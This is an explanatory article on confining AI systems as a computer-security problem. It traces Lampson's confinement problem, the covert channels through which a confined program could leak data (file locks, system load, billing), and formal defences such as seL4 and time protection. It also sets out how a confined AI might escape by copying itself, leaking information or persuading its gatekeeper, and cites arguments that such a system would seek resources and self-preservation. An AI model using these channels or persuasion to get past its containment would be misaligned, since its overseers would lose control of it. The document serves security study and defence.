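# AI confinement as a computer-security problem: from Lampson's confinement problem to proposals for a leakproof AI

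## What it means to confine an AI, and why the question arose

AI confinement means running an AI inside a closed computing environment, so that it can pass information only to permitted recipients. The practical question is whether people can get some use out of a machine without letting it do harm, when it may be more capable than its builders and they do not know its aims. A computer sealed in a vault, with no screen or cables, would harm hardly anyone, but nobody would learn anything from it, and letting people read its answers could also give it a way to do harm.

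Computer scientists faced a version of this problem with ordinary programs. They wanted to run a stranger's program without letting it leak the data it worked on, and Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gave the problem its name. Writers on superhuman AI, including a statistician, a science-fiction novelist and a philosopher, came to a similar question separately. Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and understanding it requires only a few ideas about how computers work.

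### Programs, sandboxes and virtual machines

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. A modern computer runs hundreds of programs at once, and they share its processor, memory and network connection. The operating system is the software that keeps them apart. It decides which program runs next and for how long, gives each its own memory, and manages the files. To open a letter, a word processor sends a request to the operating system, which grants or refuses it, rather than reading the disk directly. The trusted core that enforces these limits is called the supervisor, and an error in it can undo any restriction built on top.

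On a traditional desktop system, a program inherits the permissions of whoever starts it, so a free game could in principle read the player's tax returns. A sandbox is a restricted environment that takes most of those permissions away. Web browsers use one to run the code that almost every page sends them. The sandbox lets that code draw on the screen and exchange data with its own website, but blocks access to the visitor's files.

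A virtual machine is an imitation computer, made of software, that runs on a real one. It provides what looks like a processor, a disk and a network card, and a whole operating system can run on them. The disk may be one large file on the host computer, so a program that wipes it destroys only that file. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a set of slides for an introductory security course, presents virtual machines and sandboxes as ways of isolating a program in answer to Lampson's problem.

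Both still leave the untrusted program on the same physical hardware as other software. A stricter measure is an air gap, where the computer has no network connection and people carry data to and from it by hand. Designers can combine these measures. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed Guillotine, a hypervisor (the software that creates and runs virtual machines) for AI models that they treat as potentially rogue. Guillotine uses an air gap along with hardware-enforced limits and fail-safes, like the containment structures of a nuclear power plant.

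A virtual machine, which imitates a computer, is easy to confuse with a virtual world, which imitates an environment with its own objects and laws of physics. An AI might spend its whole existence acting in a virtual world, as a character does in a video game. Some proposals for confining AI rely on virtual worlds, which still have to run on a real computer with a real supervisor.

### Treating a program as an adversary

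Ordinary software testing looks for mistakes. The tester tries typical and odd inputs, checks the results, and assumes that a fault will appear in the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Security engineers drop that assumption. They ask what the worst possible program could do with the same access, and they design the limits for that program. The aim is a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing whether the actual program is harmless.

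Lampson's note explains why someone might want to confine a program. A customer gives data to a service program that somebody else owns. The program might not perform as advertised, or it might leak the customer's data to the program's owner. Bad results give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no trace, so the customer cannot wait for one to happen and then react. Lampson therefore wanted a way to confine any program. He accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement, provided that none could leak.

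In that story the program's owner is hostile, and the program carries out the owner's scheme. With an advanced AI, the worry is that the program itself could originate the scheme. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collects the reasons for taking this seriously, none of which requires malice. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks, including new ones.) Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argue that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a system that pursued its goal efficiently would tend to copy itself, break into other machines and gather resources. Designers' good intentions may not be enough either, because nobody has managed to write down human values exactly. A machine built to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences might alter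 their brains so that they want things that are easy to provide.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that programmers who write an AI directly can at least try to write its goals. He adds that if they produce it through learning or simulated evolution, they choose the starting state, the algorithm and the rewards, but can only influence the result.

Greater intelligence might also bring good aims with it. Chalmers contrasts David Hume's view, on which a system can have any values however rational it is, with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right and greater intelligence means greater rationality, a superhuman machine might turn out benign without being designed that way. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain. Even when designers have tried to make a system benign, he expects them to want to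 verify that it is before they give it free access to the world.

Verifying that an AI is safe requires running it, which may itself be dangerous. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a survey of how to build a container for such tests, starts from the concern that some goals would give a system of human-level intelligence or above a reason to tamper with the test. Confinement is meant to make the test safe enough to carry out, but it does not change the system's goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore class it as an external constraint, distinct from both social measures such as regulation and attempts to build an AI that is safe by design.

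### AI, AI+ and AI++

How hard a system is to confine presumably depends on how capable it is. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of capability. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a system would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The levels are not evenly spaced, so a machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human would count as AI+ but might be nowhere near AI++.

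In these definitions, Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, though he grants that people might dispute this. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so a system with superintelligent outputs qualifies as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. Running the same mind a thousand times faster does not make it more intelligent by his definition, though it could make it harder to guard.

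The labels are part of an argument that each level leads to the next. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design one better than any they could have designed, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same. The result is usually called an intelligence explosion, or the singularity.

Chalmers shows how abrupt the process might be if speed grew as well. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and every successor does the same. The generations then take two calendar years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. After ten generations the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes sense of "10 percent". Chalmers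 acknowledges that physical limits would end the series at some point, and that a disaster or a decision not to go ahead could keep it from happening at all.

Confinement is complicated because the AI may improve while it is confined. People could lock up an AI and later find that they were guarding an AI+. Chalmers thinks that many such rounds of improvement could in principle take place inside a virtual world.

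### What "escape" can mean

People who warn that an AI might escape can have quite different events in mind.

The most literal form of escape is for the program's code to get out. An AI is partly a set of files, and a copy that reaches a suitable computer elsewhere can run there even while the original is under guard. Switching off the machine in the laboratory would not stop the copy. One danger described in *The AGI Containment Problem* is that a system under test might make copies of itself on the internet.

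Lampson was concerned that information could also get out while the code stayed where it was. For example, a service program could hide a customer's secret in the exact amount of its bill, which the program's owner was going to see anyway. The amount of information leaked is a poor guide to the damage. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) applies Lampson's problem to present-day AI agents and observes that a single bit can do much of the harm when the secret is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

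Code is itself information, but these two kinds of escape are distinct because a hidden channel far too slow to let the program out may still be fast enough to leak a secret. A channel that carries one bit per second would need about 250 years to transmit a program of one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, but only 14 seconds to transmit a four-digit PIN.

Writers use the word "leak" in different senses, which causes some confusion. For Lampson, a leak occurs when data reaches someone the customer did not want to have it. Chalmers uses the word more broadly, and says that some information leaks out of a virtual world as soon as anyone observes that world. In the narrower sense, information leaks only if nobody authorised its release, so an answer that the operators asked for is not a leak, even if it later harms them.

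In the remaining kind of escape, the program influences people outside without moving any code or passing unauthorised information. For example, a confined AI might correctly answer a medical question on the screen provided for that purpose. The gatekeeper, the person with the power to release the system, might be so impressed that they connect it to the internet in the hope of more. Or the gatekeeper might never release it, but people outside might build a device from its instructions without understanding what the device does. In either case, the AI influences people without doing anything that file permissions or network filters would block.

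One kind of escape can lead to another, as when an AI persuades a gatekeeper to carry out a disk containing its code. But the defences are largely separate. An air gap stops a program from copying itself over a network but doesn't stop it from persuading someone who is reading the screen.

### The main works in order

Seven works carry most of the argument about confining a superhuman machine, or supply the terms for it:

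- I. J. Good (1965), a statistician, argued in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" that such a machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.
- Lampson (1973) asked how to keep an untrusted program from passing on its user's data, and listed the ways in which it might.
- Eric Drexler (1986), best known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested in *Engines of Creation* that people could hold superhuman machines under confinement and examine their results safely.
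- Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied to Drexler that confinement was "intrinsically impractical"; Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, reported two trials in which one person played a confined AI and tried, over a text chat, to talk another into letting it out.
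- Chalmers (2010) described a "leakproof singularity", in which AI develops inside a virtual world that nothing can leave, and asked whether anyone could achieve it.
- Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, an article that later writers usually date to 2012, took up Chalmers's proposal, restated it as a confinement problem on Lampson's model, and offered a protocol for a more secure environment.

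## Lampson's confinement problem of 1973

Lampson's note fills three pages of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. The problem arose because people had started to share computers. Lampson (2015) recalled in a talk, *Perspectives on Security*, that keeping data safe was easy in the 1950s because users brought their data to the machine, controlled it while they worked, and took everything away afterwards. From about 1963, timesharing let many people use one machine at once. Each wanted the equivalent of a private computer, but they also wanted to share data and programs.

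Some of those programs were for rent. Rotenberg's MIT doctoral thesis, *Making Computers Keep Secrets* (1973), gives the example of an engineer at company G who wants to analyse a circuit with a program written by a competitor, company R. The program needs the circuit design as input, but the engineer won't use it if R will learn the design. Somebody could audit the program for code that reports back to R, but Rotenberg thought this would be very expensive because people have to do it, and preferred to build an environment in which the program could not leak the design.

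### The customer and the service

Lampson states the problem in general terms, calling the program that asks for work the customer and the program that does it the service. The service's owner is a separate party who should not see the customer's data. However, the owner may have other programs running on the same machine and normally gets a copy of the bill.

Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading or changing anything the customer had not granted it access to, and a cautious customer would grant only what the job required. The service also needs protection, since its code may be a trade secret, but Lampson sets that aside and focuses on the data the customer has to hand over. File permissions can control whether the service may read a circuit design, but not what it does with the design afterwards. Schroeder de Witt says the note greatly influenced computer security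 because it exposed this limit of access control.

Once the service has the customer's data, it can harm the customer by performing badly or by leaking the data. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad performance except certifying the program, which means establishing in advance that it does what it should. Leaks are harder to notice, but he had some hope that technical safeguards could prevent them, and his note deals only with leaks.

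The safeguards have to work on any program, so nobody needs to read the program's code, understand its method or judge whether its author is honest. A program that tries to get around the safeguards may get stuck.

Inspecting the code is even less feasible when it does not exist until the job has started. *Sharing is caring* (2026) describes applications built on AI agents that generate and execute code as they run, and treats preventing leaks between the applications' components as a modern version of Lampson's problem.

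### Leaks 0 to 4: memory, files, messages and the bill

To give readers some intuition before he states any rules, Lampson lists ways for a service to leak, numbering them from 0.

In leak 0, which requires only that the service have memory, the service keeps the customer's data after the job is done, waits until its owner calls it, and returns the data as if it were an ordinary result. In leak 1, the service writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, where the owner can collect it later.

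Forbidding permanent files would not be enough, because the service can give its owner access to a temporary file it creates (leak 2). If the owner checks for the file often enough, they can read it before the service finishes and the file disappears. Programs need temporary files for intermediate results, and Lampson thought that banning them would constrain the service unreasonably. In leak 3, the service sends a message to a program that the owner controls, using the operating system's facility for messages between running programs.

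Leak 4 is the bill. If the customer's secret is the PIN 4217, the service can reveal it to its owner by charging $42.17. A bill with 1,024 possible values can carry up to 10 bits, so restricting bills to four possible values reduces the leak to at most two bits. Lampson thought that such restrictions could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The service can also leak information through the amount of computer time it uses, if its owner pays for that time. Making the customer pay instead prevents this.

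### Leak 5: a message made of open and closed files

Many systems stop one program from reading a file while another is writing to it, because it might otherwise read a mixture of old and new data. Programmers call this an interlock, or a file lock. If a program tries to open a locked file, the system refuses, which reveals that another program has the file open.

Suppose the service has permission to read certain files that its owner can write. It cannot put the customer's data into them. But it can open a file or leave it closed, and the owner's program can discover which by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson, who credits this example and leak 6 to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, points out that the file now works as a shared Boolean variable, a stored value that is either true or false. Three short procedures are enough to operate it:

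- To set the value to true, a program tries to open the file, and keeps trying until it succeeds.
- To set it to false, the program closes the file.
- To test the value, a program tries to open the file. A refusal means true. If the file opens, the value is false, and the program closes it again at once.

The first procedure must try repeatedly because a test briefly opens the file, and any attempt to set the value at that moment would fail.

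A single variable can't carry a message by itself. If the receiver looks twice and the file is open both times, it could be seeing one 1 or two in a row. The programs need a way to mark where each bit begins and ends, so Lampson uses three files. The state of `data` gives the bit, `sendclock` signals that a bit is ready, and `receiveclock` signals that the receiver has recorded it. To send a 1 and then a 0, starting with all three files closed, the programs proceed like this:

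| Step | Program | Action | `data` | `sendclock` | `receiveclock` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service | Opens `data`, for a 1 | open | closed | closed |
| 2 | Service | Opens `sendclock` | open | open | closed |
| 3 | Receiver | Detects that `sendclock` is open, tests `data`, records 1 | open | open | closed |
| 4 | Receiver | Opens `receiveclock` | open | open | open |
| 5 | Service | Detects that `receiveclock` is open, closes `sendclock` | open | closed | open |
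| 6 | Receiver | Detects that `sendclock` is closed, closes `receiveclock` | open | closed | closed |
| 7 | Service | Detects that `receiveclock` is closed, closes `data`, for a 0 | closed | closed | closed |
| 8 | Service | Opens `sendclock` | closed | open | closed |
| 9 | Receiver | Detects that `sendclock` is open, tests `data`, records 0 | closed | open | closed |

The receiver then opens `receiveclock`, and the programs finish the second bit as they finished the first. Neither has to run at a steady speed, because each waits for the other. Fourteen such rounds would be enough to send a four-digit PIN. An honest program could also make any single one of these requests to open or close a file.

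Lampson only described this channel, but later researchers built similar ones. In *MES-Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and Qu (2022) sent about 7 kilobits per second through file locks on Linux, with fewer than 1 percent of the bits wrong. They also call Lampson's version flawed, arguing that an attacker who can read and write a file could pass the data through it directly. They seem to overlook that Lampson lets the service only read the files, while its owner may write them, so the service cannot put data into them directly.

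### Leak 6: the load on the machine

The service can also signal to its owner without sharing any files. Programs on one computer compete for the processor and the disk, so each affects how fast the others run. The service can send a message by varying how much it calculates relative to how much it reads and writes, or by varying its paging rate, which is how often the system moves parts of its memory to or from the disk. Another program running at the same time receives the message by observing the machine's performance.

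Shmatikov gives a simple scheme of this kind in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. The sender uses its whole turn on the processor to send a 1 and gives up its turn immediately to send a 0. The receiver measures how soon it gets the processor back.

Other people's programs also affect the load, so the receiver will often misread the signal. Lampson answers from information theory that if the service affects the system's performance at all, a suitable encoding will get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

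The simplest such encoding is repetition. Suppose the receiver reads each signal correctly only 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. If the service repeats every bit 101 times and the receiver takes the majority value, it will get about 98 percent of the bits right. Better codes need fewer signals. The capacity of this channel is about 0.03 bits per signal, so in principle about 35 signals per bit are enough to make errors as rare as the two parties like. A customer therefore can't rely on noise from a busy machine to prevent the leak.

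### Isolation, transitivity and trust

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it must not preserve information from one call to the next. This prevents leak 0. He thought the rule was quite easy to enforce in most existing systems. In ALGOL, a programming language of the time, a procedure keeps nothing between calls if it uses no global variables, which belong to the whole program, and no "own" variables, which hold their values until the next call.

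Fenton, whose *Memoryless Subsystems* appeared in 1974, considered such systems difficult to implement. He and Lampson disagree partly because they define "memoryless" differently. Lampson requires only that the program retain no information, while Fenton requires that it be unable to communicate any unauthorised information about its input, which is close to the whole of confinement.

Adding a rule of total isolation is enough to guarantee that a memoryless program is confined. Under this rule, the program makes no calls on any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that it causes. Lampson dismisses the rule as impractical because the supervisor is also a program. To prevent leak 5, the rule would have to forbid even requests to open a file. Leak 6 does not depend on explicit requests, because the supervisor also takes control whenever a program reads from a disk, needs a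 part of its memory that is not loaded, or uses up its turn on the processor. A program that never caused any of these events could hardly do useful work on a shared computer.

Under the weaker rule of transitivity, a confined program can call another program, but the called program must also be confined unless it is trusted. This is possible because confinement is a constraint on how a program runs, and the same constraint can apply to any program that it calls. If the service uses a sorting routine from another company, for example, the routine can also be confined so that it cannot pass on the data. The supervisor cannot be confined in this way because it has to serve both confined and unconfined programs. The customer therefore has to trust it, which for Lampson means believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program to do so.

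A supervisor that isn't designed to leak data can still be untrustworthy in this sense. In leak 5, the supervisor only enforces a sensible rule about files, but the data still gets out.

It also matters who runs the supervisor. Rotenberg wanted a third party to be responsible for the protected environment, rather than the company renting out the program or the one using it. The logical choice, Rotenberg thought, was the administration of the shared computer. Many online services now run on their providers' own machines, where there may be no such third party. In *Ryoan*, Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) designed a sandbox for that situation, for uses such as tax preparation and health analysis. It runs in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects from the operating system. Users have to trust the sandbox and the processor, but not the provider's operating system.

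### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

A trustworthy supervisor has to guard against every possible leak, so its designers must list all the channels and block each one. Lampson expected the number of channels to be surprisingly large, though finite. He conceded that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the full range he could think of, and he treated them as a complete list for the sake of what he called a plausibility argument. The rules that follow are therefore only as good as the list of channels people apply them to.

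Rotenberg had set out to prevent every unauthorised release of information and concluded that he could not, roughly because computers are not closed systems. Screens emit light that a camera can record, processors emit radio waves, and printers produce paper that people can copy. Lampson's note defines confinement more narrowly, in terms of what a program can transmit to other programs. In his 2015 talk, however, Lampson listed radiation and power consumption alongside timing as covert channels, under the motto "Abstractions don't keep secrets". An operating system can make it appear that a program has a computer to itself, but the program still runs on shared hardware, and its activity has physical effects.

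The 1973 note sorts the channels into three classes. Storage channels use anything the supervisor stores that the service can write and an unconfined program can later read. Legitimate channels are the service's intended outputs, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the system load.

Lampson counts leak 5 as a storage channel. The supervisor has to record whether a file is open, and another program can find out, so the file's status can hold data even though nobody designed it to. Usage later changed. Shmatikov, for example, lists locks among the covert channels.

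Lampson thought that a supervisor could block storage channels with fairly straightforward techniques. For leak 5, he proposed that the supervisor make a copy when another program tries to write to a file that the confined program is reading. The confined program then reads the copy, and the other program's write succeeds, so it cannot detect that the file was being read. In the example above, the receiver would never detect that `sendclock` was open, and would wait forever for the first bit. Lampson considered it harder to identify everything in the system that can serve as storage, and he did not discuss storage channels further.

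### Masking and enforcement

Lampson proposes a single principle, which he calls masking, for both legitimate and covert channels. The confined program must let its caller determine everything that goes into these channels. For example, if the customer fixes the amount of the bill, the service cannot hide a PIN in it.

Lampson points out that industrial customers already wrote their own bills, though he admits the idea sounds absurd. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer works out the price and sends a purchase order for that amount, and the vendor can turn the order down. A trusted intermediary could do the calculation automatically. A refusal that depended on the confidential data would leak information to the service's owner if the owner could observe it, so the service would presumably have to accept or reject the price before it read the data.

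To mask a covert channel, the customer specifies the program's effect on the machine, for example that a job will occupy the processor for ten seconds and read the disk 100 times a second, whatever the data. A hostile service has no reason to comply, so Lampson adds an enforcement rule, which requires the supervisor to make the program's behaviour match the specification. The supervisor might slow the program down, or generate spurious disk accesses when it makes too few. The owner's program would then observe the same load whatever the secret was. A job that needed more than ten seconds would presumably have to stop unfinished, the kind of failure Lampson was willing to accept.

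None of this restricts the answer the service returns to the customer. A wrong or harmful answer falls under the injury Lampson set aside at the start, and it matters much more when the confined program is a superhuman AI.

Lampson calls enforcement "conceptually straightforward" but warns that it may take a lot of computing resources. Slowing programs down and making unnecessary disk reads both waste a machine that people share in order to use it efficiently. A less wasteful alternative, for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, is to limit the capacity of the covert channels. If the supervisor can hold them to a total of one bit per minute, a ten-minute job can leak about 10 bits, which is not quite enough for an arbitrary four-digit PIN.

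Hunt and colleagues combined strict rules with this kind of compromise. Programs in their sandbox process each input once and then keep nothing, as Lampson's first rule requires. Output size is a fixed function of input size, so a program cannot signal through the length of its reply. They limit signalling through running time to one use per request, but do not claim to block it. A single use can still carry more than one bit. If a program could choose among 1,024 running times that its owner could tell apart, it would leak 10 bits with every request.

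## What security research found about closing covert channels

Lampson wanted designers to list every channel and block it. In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner suggested that formal rules about reading and writing could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency. Channels that depend on timing looked much harder to close, because doing so seemed to slow the whole machine unreasonably. Over the next two decades, researchers and the US government largely settled for finding such channels, measuring them and slowing them down.

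### Rules for storage and the problem of time

The rules came from military computing, where documents carry labels such as "confidential" and "secret". *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), a review of forty years of work, describes the best-known version, the Bell-LaPadula model. A program cleared for one level cannot read anything with a higher label or write to anything with a lower one. The ban on writing to a lower level, known as the star property, confines the data. If the customer's data is secret, the service has to run at the secret level to read it, and everything it writes is then secret or higher, so an owner without secret clearance can't read any of it.

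Lipner also accepted an alternative called the high-water mark, in which a new file takes the highest label of anything its creator has read. A month before Lipner presented the paper, Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that this rule could itself open a channel. If other programs can detect that a file exists, whatever its label, the service can create files for its owner's program to count. A count between 0 and 1,023 conveys ten bits. The star property seemed to avoid this by forbidding detectable files.

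Labels cannot close channels that rely on timing. Lipner observed, in Shmatikov's summary, that any program can get a rough idea of the time by reading a clock or counting the instructions it has executed. It can also choose when to act. Lipner proposed giving each program a virtual time that depended only on its own activity, so that a calculation would seem to take equally long however busy the machine was. He was unsure this was possible, because programs share resources almost everywhere and the people using them have a sense of time that the computer does not control.

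Multicians, a website about the early timesharing system Multics, describes a demonstration of a timing channel that got around the star property and sent short messages about as fast as email. To close a related channel, which worked through demand for the processor, the system's developers would have had to reserve time for the more secret programs in advance and leave the processor idle whenever those programs didn't use it.

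### Searching for channels

Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, gave designers a systematic way to look for channels. The analyst lists every attribute of the resources that programs share, and every operation that a program can request. For each pair, the analyst records whether the operation lets a program detect the attribute, change it, or both. A small matrix for the file locks in Lampson's leak 5 would look like this:

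| Attribute | Open the file | Close the file | Read from the open file | Write to the open file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the file | – | – | Detects | Changes |
| Whether the file is open | Detects and changes | Changes | – | – |

The service in leak 5 cannot write to the file, so it can signal only through the lock, shown in the second row. The analyst marks the lock as a possible channel and checks whether the two programs could coordinate well enough to use it.

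Kemmerer counts both storage and timing channels as covert channels. Crowell and colleagues report John Wray's objection that some channels have aspects of both. An example from Shmatikov fits this description. Two programs share a disk, and one signals to the other through the order in which the disk serves requests. That order depends on a stored fact, the position where the disk arm last stopped, but the receiver learns the position from a sequence of events and needs no clock.

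According to Shmatikov, one such search, of a hardened version of Unix called Secure Xenix, found 140 variables that programs could both see and alter. Programs shared 90 of them, and 25 could serve as covert channels. Some worked by counting files, much as Saltzer had described. Other apparent channels were useless because using them would crash the system. Kemmerer's method increased confidence that the list was complete but couldn't guarantee it, since the analyst never checks a resource missing from the matrix.

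### How much leakage to accept

By 1985, official US policy assumed that some covert channels would remain. The Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, set out how to grade the security of computer systems. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* acknowledges that slowing a channel often slows the system for legitimate users too, and gives three bandwidth thresholds.

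A channel faster than 100 bits per second counted as "high" bandwidth because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could print it. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system should be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators could notice a leak and respond.

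These figures are channel capacities, the highest rates at which channels can carry information while keeping errors as rare as the sender and receiver like. Claude Shannon worked out the theory for noisy communication lines in 1948. Millen (1987) connected this theory to formal models of information flow, which could show whether information flowed but not how fast.

Suppose that each signal is a 0 or a 1, and that the receiver misreads it with probability *p*, independently of the other signals. The capacity in bits per signal is then

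*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A covert channel with two possible signals can carry one bit per signal if the receiver makes no errors. If the receiver misreads 49 percent of the signals, the capacity falls to about 0.0003 bits per signal, so the sender needs roughly 3,500 signals for every bit. At 1,000 signals per second, that is still about 0.3 bits per second. The capacity reaches zero only at 50 percent, when the receiver does no better than guessing. Less noise than that slows the channel but doesn't close it. To close it, the supervisor has to make what the receiver observes independent of what the sender does.

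The thresholds look less comfortable when converted into amounts of data. A 256-bit key, a common size for strong encryption, takes 2,560 seconds to leak at 0.1 bits per second:

| Rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 394 megabytes |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 3.9 megabytes |
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 394 kilobytes |

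Even the slowest of these channels, right at the audit threshold, would leak the text of a short novel in a year. Whether that matters depends on the secret. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out from systems that fail only if information keeps flowing fast enough. It uses this distinction to challenge capacity as the standard measure. Capacity is a long-run rate, so a channel that worked for an hour and then closed for good would have a capacity of zero, even though an hour at 0.1 bits per second is enough to leak the key.

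Measuring covert channels nevertheless became routine. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center published *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, which collected good practice for the companies that built such systems and the evaluators who graded them.

### The seL4 proof

The Orange Book reserved its top division for systems whose developers had used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases that somebody tries, a proof covers every case within its assumptions. For decades, most people thought such proofs were infeasible for the actual code of an operating system.

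seL4 is a microkernel, a supervisor reduced to a few basic services such as running programs, managing memory and passing messages. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that the microkernel's 8,830 lines of C code can keep programs in separate partitions from passing information through storage channels, except where the configuration allows it. They checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker.

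Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference. The property concerns two copies of the machine that look identical from partition B and follow the same schedule, but hold different secrets in partition A, which has no permission to send anything to B. If both copies take one step, they must still look identical from B. When this holds for every possible step, it holds for any sequence of steps, so B can never learn the secret. Like Lampson, the researchers do not assume that programs behave well. They treat all programs as malicious and working together, with full knowledge of the kernel's code and configuration.

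The work took about 51 person-months, in addition to about 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the C code does what its specification requires. The team found channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. In one, a program that gave up its permission to use an object could discover whether another partition still held one, because the kernel destroys an object only when the last permission to use it disappears. The team avoided this by requiring an untouchable spare copy of every permission that crosses between partitions. As a result, nobody can remove a communication link between partitions once the system is running. The team also had to rule out all hardware interrupts except the timer's.

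The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the startup code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. If someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still hold while the registers leaked secrets from one partition to another. Lampson's problem of listing every place where information can be stored remains at the hardware level, though the list there is at least explicit.

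seL4 gives partitions fixed turns on the processor, which removes the most obvious timing signal but sometimes leaves the processor idle, as the Multics developers had foreseen. Heiser and Klein acknowledge in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that seL4's verification has no concept of time, so it cannot establish anything about timing channels. Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully prevent these channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best hope was to reduce their bandwidth.

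### Time protection

Much of the difficulty in closing covert channels comes from caches, small fast memories where the processor keeps recently used data. When one program's data displaces another's, the second program runs more slowly the next time it uses the displaced data. It can measure the delay without reading the first program's memory.

Qian Ge and colleagues proposed a general defence in *Time Protection* (2018). The operating system divides the larger caches between partitions. It cannot divide the smaller ones inside each processor core, so it clears them whenever it switches between partitions. Clearing a cache takes longer when there is more to clear, and that difference would itself be a signal. The system therefore waits until a fixed time, late enough for the worst case, before completing the switch. Lampson's enforcement rule required the same kind of deliberate waste.

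The operating system can do this only if the processor supports it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, recounts that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no way to clear several of these components, and in some cases no way to switch them off, so some channels could not be closed. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney group that develops the technique, concludes on its *Time Protection* project page that complete protection is not possible on present hardware. The group and ETH Zürich now have an experimental processor, based on the open RISC-V design, that supplies the missing features. One instruction clears everything in the core and waits until a set time, and software can divide the large cache into partitions and clear them separately.

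Work on the matching proof stopped when a grant ran out and resumed in 2025. The team has to show that while the kernel serves one partition, it touches only memory addresses that the partition's policy permits. The original method tracked these addresses as the kernel ran. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that this method had broken existing proofs in more than 685 places. The team had switched to proving that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses, but had not finished. When complete, the proof will apply only to processors with the required features.

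The first target is total isolation, which has limited use because most programs need input. Sison's group is therefore also building one-way communication. But if one partition writes to shared memory and another reads it, the reading disturbs the cache in a way the writer can detect. Copying the data between separate areas of memory closes this backward channel, at an overhead of about 19 to 34 percent per page of memory. A workaround that kept the memory shared and needed no special hardware still leaked.

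Other researchers are working on proofs about processors themselves. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design leaks no more through timing than a stated contract permits. A common contract, the constant-time policy, allows leaks of the memory addresses a program uses and the branches it takes, because careful cryptographic software keeps secrets out of both. A processor that satisfies this contract protects such software from eavesdroppers but would not confine a hostile program, which would deliberately put secrets in its addresses and branches. Trustworthy Systems therefore insists that protection must not depend on the application's cooperation.

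### Confining ordinary hostile software

Most computers have much weaker protection than seL4. In 2013, Crowell and colleagues judged the confinement problem "far from solved". They note that SELinux, a set of access restrictions built into Linux, does not address covert channels at all. HiStar, a research system designed around information flow, handles storage channels well but not timing channels. Trustworthy Systems says that no general-purpose operating system in use today can prevent timing leaks. Anyone who runs a hostile program in an ordinary sandbox should therefore assume that it can leak some of the secrets it can reach if it has an accomplice on the same machine.

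These findings do not prove that confinement is impossible. The obstacles have been lost performance, missing hardware features and the work that proofs require, and an operator who values secrecy enough can still achieve a good deal of confinement. The most direct measure is to share less. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* treats covert channels as a problem only for systems that handle several levels of secrecy at once, and considers which installations could do without such a system. A hostile program running alone on a computer has no other program to signal to through the processor or the disk. Where sharing is unavoidable, limiting the rate of a covert channel helps to protect large secrets but does little for short ones such as a PIN or an encryption key.

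A dedicated machine can still leak information through the content and timing of its authorised output, and through its power use and radio emissions. *SCHERI* (2026), which presents a defence against timing leaks and a security proof for it, explicitly excludes attacks that use power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Murray and colleagues assume that the computer running seL4 is physically secure, so someone has to control who can get near it.

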